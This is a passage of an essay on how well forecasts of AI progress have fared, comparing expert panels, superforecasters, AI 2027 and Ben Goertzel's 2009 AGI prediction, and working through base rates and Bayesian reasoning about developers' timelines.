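| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
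| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' benchmark predictions were close except on Cybench, where AI did much better than they expected, and they were too optimistic about software repair. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that their somewhat outdated starting figure explains only part of the error.

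They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. People who follow AI closely may find it hard to imagine how little attention others pay to it.

### The expert panel and the surprises of 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and has since published his record alongside the other panelists'. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was also above the panel's average, at 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

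Todd blames two mistakes. He hedged between the older pace of AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster pace continued. He also expected scores to keep rising by the same number of percentage points, although going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. A score that has just risen from 2% to 4% will reach 10% after three more periods if it keeps gaining two points, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

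The panel also seems to have expected the time horizon to grow at the older, slower pace. In late April and early May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the average over the whole record. At the recent doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would reach nearly six hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted.

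Forecasts of AI use at work and AI companies' revenue were also too low, though by less. Most panelists expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, however, may be too high.

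By his account, the public did about as badly as the superforecasters, and even the experts expected slower progress than occurred. But these errors are closely related. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming and helped sell subscriptions, so a forecaster who missed that development would have been wrong about all three. Progress was also unusually fast in this period. Someone who scored forecasts of robots and driverless cars between 2016 and 2022 could have concluded that forecasters were too optimistic.

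### The surprise in mathematics

The largest errors, including the one about the theorem milestone, concern mathematical research. In December 2024, Grace's team asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

He reports that AI solved the first of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams describes, settled another Millennium Prize problem in November. The median researcher's forecast, less than two years old, was therefore off by about 28 years.

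The expert panel came closer than the surveyed researchers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel's 50% date was therefore before 2040, at least 14 years earlier than the surveyed researchers' date, although some of the difference arises because the panel's question also counted substantial help. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, a forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

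Todd had reasonably expected AI to find having a new idea much harder than answering very hard questions that someone had already solved. Many people still make the same argument about scientific research in general. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, perhaps because a computer can check a new proof as easily as an old one. Chemists and economists have no such checker, so the gap may be larger in their fields.

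### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026. It scored one, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, as correct and the other four as missed.

| Who | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 |
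| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 |
| Elon Musk of xAI | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 |

The claims in the ledger were chosen for being the loudest, so one out of five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. By September 2025, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of over $500 million, and whether that counts as joining the workforce depends on the definition. The prediction about code looks more premature than mistaken, since AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026.

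This fits Todd's finding that what company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to longer forecasts. The deadlines for two of these have not yet passed. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo reports, and Altman expected AGI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

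Forecasts for driverless cars fared worse. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020 and did not open a public taxi service until 2025. Grace and colleagues found that in 2022 and 2023 AI researchers gave later dates for automating truck driving than they had in 2016, even though computers had since made rapid progress with language. A car has to handle rare events safely every time, so a system that is right 99% of the time isn't safe enough to drive on its own, even if it could top a benchmark.

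Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little early effect on the wider economy. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and neither GDP nor employment has since shown a large effect. The companies' revenue has been surprisingly high, but a combined $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world's output, so it could double or triple without much effect on global GDP.

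### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score than most scenarios because it includes many numbers. Its writers have graded it several times, measuring progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put overall progress at about 65%. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. At 75%, an event predicted for 20 months after publication would happen after about 27 months.

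Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic had around $65 billion by then, according to Todd.

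Lifland and colleagues acknowledge two clear misses in their predictions for mid-2026. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects into one, and surveys showed much less public attention to AI than predicted. Overestimating public attention was their largest error, and the forecasters who predicted public concern for 2025 had made the same mistake.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. The whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, but progress on uplift in AI research had been only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that this figure is low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025 and have since corrected that starting estimate.

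In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. If so, the speedup, which is the scenario's most important quantity, went from far behind the forecast to ahead of it in nine months. But the new figure comes from one company and rests partly on a guess by METR.

*AI 2027* has predicted 2025 and 2026 more accurately than most forecasts published around the same time. Its most disputed claims are about a rapid rise to superintelligence in 2027. Its accuracy about the previous two years only modestly supports those claims, because a forecaster could have got most of that period right by extending existing trends.

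### Do early benchmark results mean that human-level AI is closer?

The 2022 tournament offers some reason to think so. The superforecasters, who underestimated benchmark progress most, also gave the latest dates for advanced AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that their median was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. The milestone was a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. The AI experts gave it 9%, though only five of them answered that question. If both groups expected benchmarks to improve too slowly and based their long-range dates on the same expectations, those dates were probably too late as well.

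In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey just afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as profoundly. But the gap suggests that their long-range answers were rough impressions, much like those of the surveyed researchers.

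In the survey of predictions for 2025, however, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ in roughly this way. Erdil expects human-level AI to take several decades, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how far away it is. Fast progress on benchmarks can't settle their disagreement, because both of them allowed for it.

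Forecasters have also been wrong about the order in which AI would acquire abilities. Alexander found almost no correlation between the order in which the 2022 group expected milestones and the order in which they arrived. The 2016 group expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066, five years after HLMI. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can prove theorems, but they suggest that researchers expected advanced mathematics to be among the last abilities AI acquired. AI was doing advanced mathematics by 2026, when the best public model still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

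The 28-year error in the mathematics forecast could mean that AI is decades ahead of schedule and will soon do the rest of human work, or that mathematics, like chess, needed much less of human intelligence than people assumed. The second explanation accounts for why the surprise was so much larger in mathematics than elsewhere. But it is incomplete, because revenue and the use of AI at work also exceeded the forecasts, and scores on the freelance projects rose very quickly. Timelines based on the slower progress that forecasters expected before 2025 should therefore move earlier, but by much less than 28 years.

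The panel's longer-range forecasts will be a better test. In 2025 its experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, roughly three times the share at the end of 2025. Reaching that level two or three years early would be stronger evidence than another perfect benchmark score, though AI could assist with that much work without being able to do any one person's job.

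## How much weight does a ten-year forecast from a developer deserve?

A developer's ten-year forecast should change an outsider's estimate only slightly, unless it comes with results that other people can check. Developers tend to be optimistic, often gain from predicting an early date, and rarely find out how accurate their long-range forecasts are. In 2009, a simple base rate put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at about 16%, and a design document was not enough evidence to raise that to 80%. But developers of working systems see results before anyone else, so their forecasts for the next year or two are more useful.

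### Optimists enter the field

People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to make a career of building it. Suppose 100 students know the same amount about AI, and half expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60. If 30 of the optimists but only 5 of the pessimists go into research on it, 86% of the new researchers will be optimists, even though they know no more about AI than the other students.

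Real forecasts fit this pattern. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the people in Armstrong and Sotala's collection by occupation. The table gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000, with sample sizes from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
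| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. About 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher, according to *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015).

The gap may exist because AGI researchers know more, so it doesn't prove that they are biased. If they are closest to the work, they will notice progress first, other AI researchers will hear about some of it, and the public will hear last. Both this difference in knowledge and selection would produce the order of dates shown in the table. Grace considered whether the spread of dates could separate the explanations. Selection should make AGI researchers resemble the most optimistic part of the wider field, while knowledge might make their dates cluster more tightly.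 She found that all the explanations roughly fitted the data.

AI Impacts treats the gap, about two decades, as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. The effect may well be smaller. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked everyone the same question, and the people from AGI conferences gave dates only ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did.

Selection explains only part of Goertzel's forecast. His date of 2019 was 14 years earlier than the median forecast among AGI researchers, who had been through the same selection.

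### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. It affects forecasts for the whole field, because a researcher who expects to build AGI within ten years must also expect AGI to exist by then. Grace suggests that it might shorten every AGI researcher's estimate by a similar fraction. Counted from 2010, the AGI researchers' median in the table is 23 years away and the other median is 41, so their wait is a little over half as long. But selection could produce the same ratio, and nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from the planning fallacy.

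The usual remedy is to set the plan aside and look at how long comparable projects took. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson listed 11 major scientific and technological advances that researchers had deliberately pursued, and the median time to success was 75 years. Counting 75 years from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 would put human-level AI in 2031. The list includes only successes, so it probably makes ambitious research look faster than it is.

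Goertzel's plan was especially vulnerable to this error because it could only allow for the research problems he already knew about.

### Who gains from an early date?

Someone who expects AGI in 200 years has little reason to give a talk about it, so published forecasts are probably earlier than unpublished ones. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates that this shifts published forecasts by less than a decade.

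A developer who needs money has a stronger reason to give an early date, since few funders will pay for fifty years of work. Goertzel, for example, attached budgets to his forecasts. Still, no one has reliably measured how much fundraising changes developers' dates, and a sincerely optimistic developer can give the same forecast.

Optimism seems the better explanation for a forecast by Victor Taelin, a programmer. In 2024 he said he was willing to bet a six-figure sum that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, marks his prediction as false. By 2026, however, other companies' language models were writing computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. By his own definition, Taelin's date was therefore not far off, but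 he was wrong about which company would get there.

A forecast can also help make itself true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a timetable that manufacturers tried to keep to. An early date for AGI might similarly attract the money and staff that bring AGI closer. This is a reason to take a well-funded company's target more seriously than the same date from a small group. OpenCog's forecasts, however, didn't attract the money in time.

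### Forecasters get little feedback

A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Someone who makes one ten-year forecast each decade will see three or four results in a career, which is too few to learn from.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are, and concluded that we can learn very little from past ones. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might describe a program that can only do IQ tests. Few forecasters gave probabilities. As far as he could tell, the organisers and funders of even the best-known studies never checked the results later, so the participants had little reason to try hard.

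Some of the best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates. Accuracy fell at three to five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

A good record on short-term forecasts doesn't show that someone's long-term forecasts are reliable. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Those long-term views were about risk rather than when AGI would arrive, but the same problem probably applies to AGI timelines. A developer may predict next year's benchmark scores very well without having any special insight into the next decade.

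### Definitions and conditions can protect a forecast

A loose definition makes a forecast hard to refute. When an interviewer asked Pei Wang, the designer of NARS, about AI "roughly as good as humans", he took this to mean, according to AI Impacts, a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if its behaviour and abilities differ. By that standard, a version of NARS could reach human level without being able to do any human job. Nils Nilsson changed a similar question to one about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. A reader who saw only the two men's dates would assume they were predicting the same thing.

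Conditions can also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on a talk in which Goertzel recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". A positive singularity is a transformation of the world by advanced AI that turns out well. He said he had only seven years left, then added that it had been ten years "if we really tried". The remark sounds half joking, but nobody can say when humanity has really tried, so no amount of waiting could disprove the forecast.

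"About $3 million a year" is a much better condition because anyone can check whether the money arrived. But to forecast what will actually happen, a reader also has to estimate how likely the funding is. If she gives the funding a 20% chance, accepts Goertzel's 80% chance of success with it and puts the chance without it at 5%, her overall probability is (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2, or 20%, so a headline that said "80% within ten years" would badly mislead her.

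### What would have justified 80%?

By 2009, researchers had tried to build human-level AI for 53 years without success. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 16% chance of success within the next ten years, or odds of 10 to 54. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

Goertzel needed evidence to raise the odds of AGI within ten years from 10/54 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is how likely it would be if AGI were coming within ten years, divided by how likely it would be if AGI weren't. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so he needed a ratio of 4 ÷ (10/54), or about 22.

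He had a 900-page book about the design, a partly built system and some small demonstrations. A project on course for success would almost certainly have had these, but unsuccessful projects have them too. A ratio of 22 would require that at most about one unsuccessful project in 22 could have produced anything comparable. Yet Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 84 architectures that developers had built, most of which had done more than a simple demonstration. By 1973, Michie had seen working examples of nearly every part he wanted. A ratio of two or three seems more reasonable, and a ratio of three would have raised the 16% to 36%.

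The funding condition doesn't close the gap, because even enormous extra funding barely moved the dates in the AGI-09 survey that AI Impacts summarises.

A toddler-level agent would have been far stronger evidence, because no unsuccessful project had ever produced one. Several smaller results could also have been enough. Three independent results, each three times as likely if AGI was coming as if it was not, would give a combined likelihood ratio of 27. Three demonstrations that relied on the same handwritten knowledge would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

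### Is the base rate arbitrary?

The probability given by Laplace's rule depends on when the counting starts. Davidson also considered starting in 1800, around the industrial revolution, and in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. In 2009, counting from 1800 would have given human-level AI a 5% chance within ten years, and counting from 2000 would have given it 50%.

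The unit of time is arbitrary too. If each year counts as one attempt, the rule implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Counting each month instead raises the ten-year chance to 99%. By 2009 the choice hardly mattered, since both units gave a 16% chance for the next decade. But the rule put too high a probability on AGI by 1966, and its later estimates remain somewhat too high.

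Davidson's repair, which he calls semi-informative priors, is to choose a sensible chance for the first year by looking at other ambitious research. He favoured a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. If the first-year chance is 1 in *N* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

This is the simplest version of his method, and Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. The table applies it to 2009.

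| Chance in the first year | Chance of human-level AI within ten years | Strength of evidence needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 16% | 22 |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 61 |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 141 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 421 |

So the repair makes Goertzel's 80% harder to justify. Evidence with a strength of three would have raised Davidson's central figure only from 3% to 8%. The repair also makes the starting year matter much less. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, counting from 1800 gives 2% and counting from 2000 gives 3%.

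The definition of an attempt matters more. Davidson also tried counting attempts by research effort and computing power instead of years. Both were growing so fast that the coming years would contain an unusually large number of attempts, which made AGI by 2036 two to four times as likely. Combining the methods in 2021, he gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, and thought that other reasonable inputs could give anything from 1% to 18%.

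A critic quoted on the page of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of identical attempts. He compared his results with those of models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and a few decades into the forecast the two agreed to within a factor of two. That is a fair defence of the rough size of his numbers, though he says his arguments for the first-year chance are fairly weak.

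A more important limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how capable current systems are. This probably made the base rate too high in 2009, because the best systems then were nowhere near human level, and it probably makes the base rate too low in 2026.

### Do developers know something outsiders don't?

Developers see their results first, sometimes months before the public does. In 2025, most forecasts by the outside experts on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* were for much less progress than company leaders predicted. Todd found that the leaders' predictions have been more accurate since then.

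Some companies have been too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but by November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Inside information can also change outsiders' forecasts. When METR reported on Anthropic's internal data, Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates forward by years.

But developers can misread what they see. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools date from early 2025 and are now obsolete, but the trial suggests that anyone can misjudge their own progress.

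*2025 in AI predictions* also rates forecasts less favourably than Todd does. Of the 12 forecasts about 2025 that it grades, ten were wholly or mostly wrong, and nine of those ten overestimated progress. It notes that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. Todd judges company leaders more kindly partly because he allows for delay.

The developers' advantage also shrinks the further ahead they forecast, because a company can test the model it will release next spring but not the one it will release in 2036. In 2009 Goertzel knew OpenCog better than any outsider, but the crucial uncertainty was whether the finished parts would work together, and neither he nor his critics had seen that happen.

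### What changed between 2009 and 2026?

Today's leading developers have working systems with paying customers, and outsiders have measured how fast those systems improve. OpenCog had no comparable series of results. The companies have already raised the money, so they can't blame a missed date on lack of funding as easily as Goertzel could.

These are real advantages, but they help more in predicting the general direction of progress than in predicting a particular year. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals but specific dates as weak ones. An outsider can therefore accept that progress is fast and still doubt that AGI will arrive in 2028.

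The measurements need some care because companies have an interest in them. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day the company announced its o3 model's results. Investment shows that investors believe in rapid progress, but they could be wrong. A company that has raised billions also has even more reason than Goertzel had to give an early date.

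The most useful change is that many forecasts now include claims that can be checked within a year. *AI 2027* made predictions that its writers could grade after ten months, when progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at that pace, the rise to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Readers could see how wrong the scenario had been and in which direction to correct it.

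Short deadlines also let readers see when a forecaster keeps moving the date. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". If he had said "within ten years" in 2024, nobody could have shown he was wrong until 2034.

### Six questions for any forecast

The table uses the same questions to compare Goertzel's 2009 forecast of human-level AI within ten years with OpenAI's September 2026 target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

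| Question | Goertzel, 2009 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would count? | Human-level AI, with no agreed test | AI that does research, a narrower goal than AGI |
| How likely is it? | 80% | No probability, because it is a target |
| What has to happen first? | About $3 million a year in funding | No similar condition, since the company already has staff, computers and revenue |
| What should appear along the way? | A toddler-level agent, which never appeared | An "automated research intern", which OpenAI says it has built |
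| How did earlier forecasts do? | "Ten years" in 2006, if people really tried | Too early about AI agents joining the workforce, too late about discoveries |
| What does the forecaster gain? | Money for the project | Investment, customers and staff |

Goertzel's forecast does better than OpenAI's on two of the questions. He gave a probability and a definite price, so a reader could work out what he was claiming. But he had no result that an unsuccessful project would have been unlikely to produce. A careful funder in 2009 might have given human-level AI by 2019 a chance of around 10%, even with the money. She could have doubted his date and still funded the work, because $30 million over ten years would have been very cheap for a one-in-ten chance of success.

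OpenAI's target deserves more weight as a guide to the near future, since the deadline is only 15 months away and the company has published relevant figures. Its agents succeed on an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which is still far from being able to run research projects that last for months. If the rate on comparable tasks reaches 70% by the summer of 2027, March 2028 will look much more plausible. If it stalls near 50%, OpenAI will probably miss the deadline.
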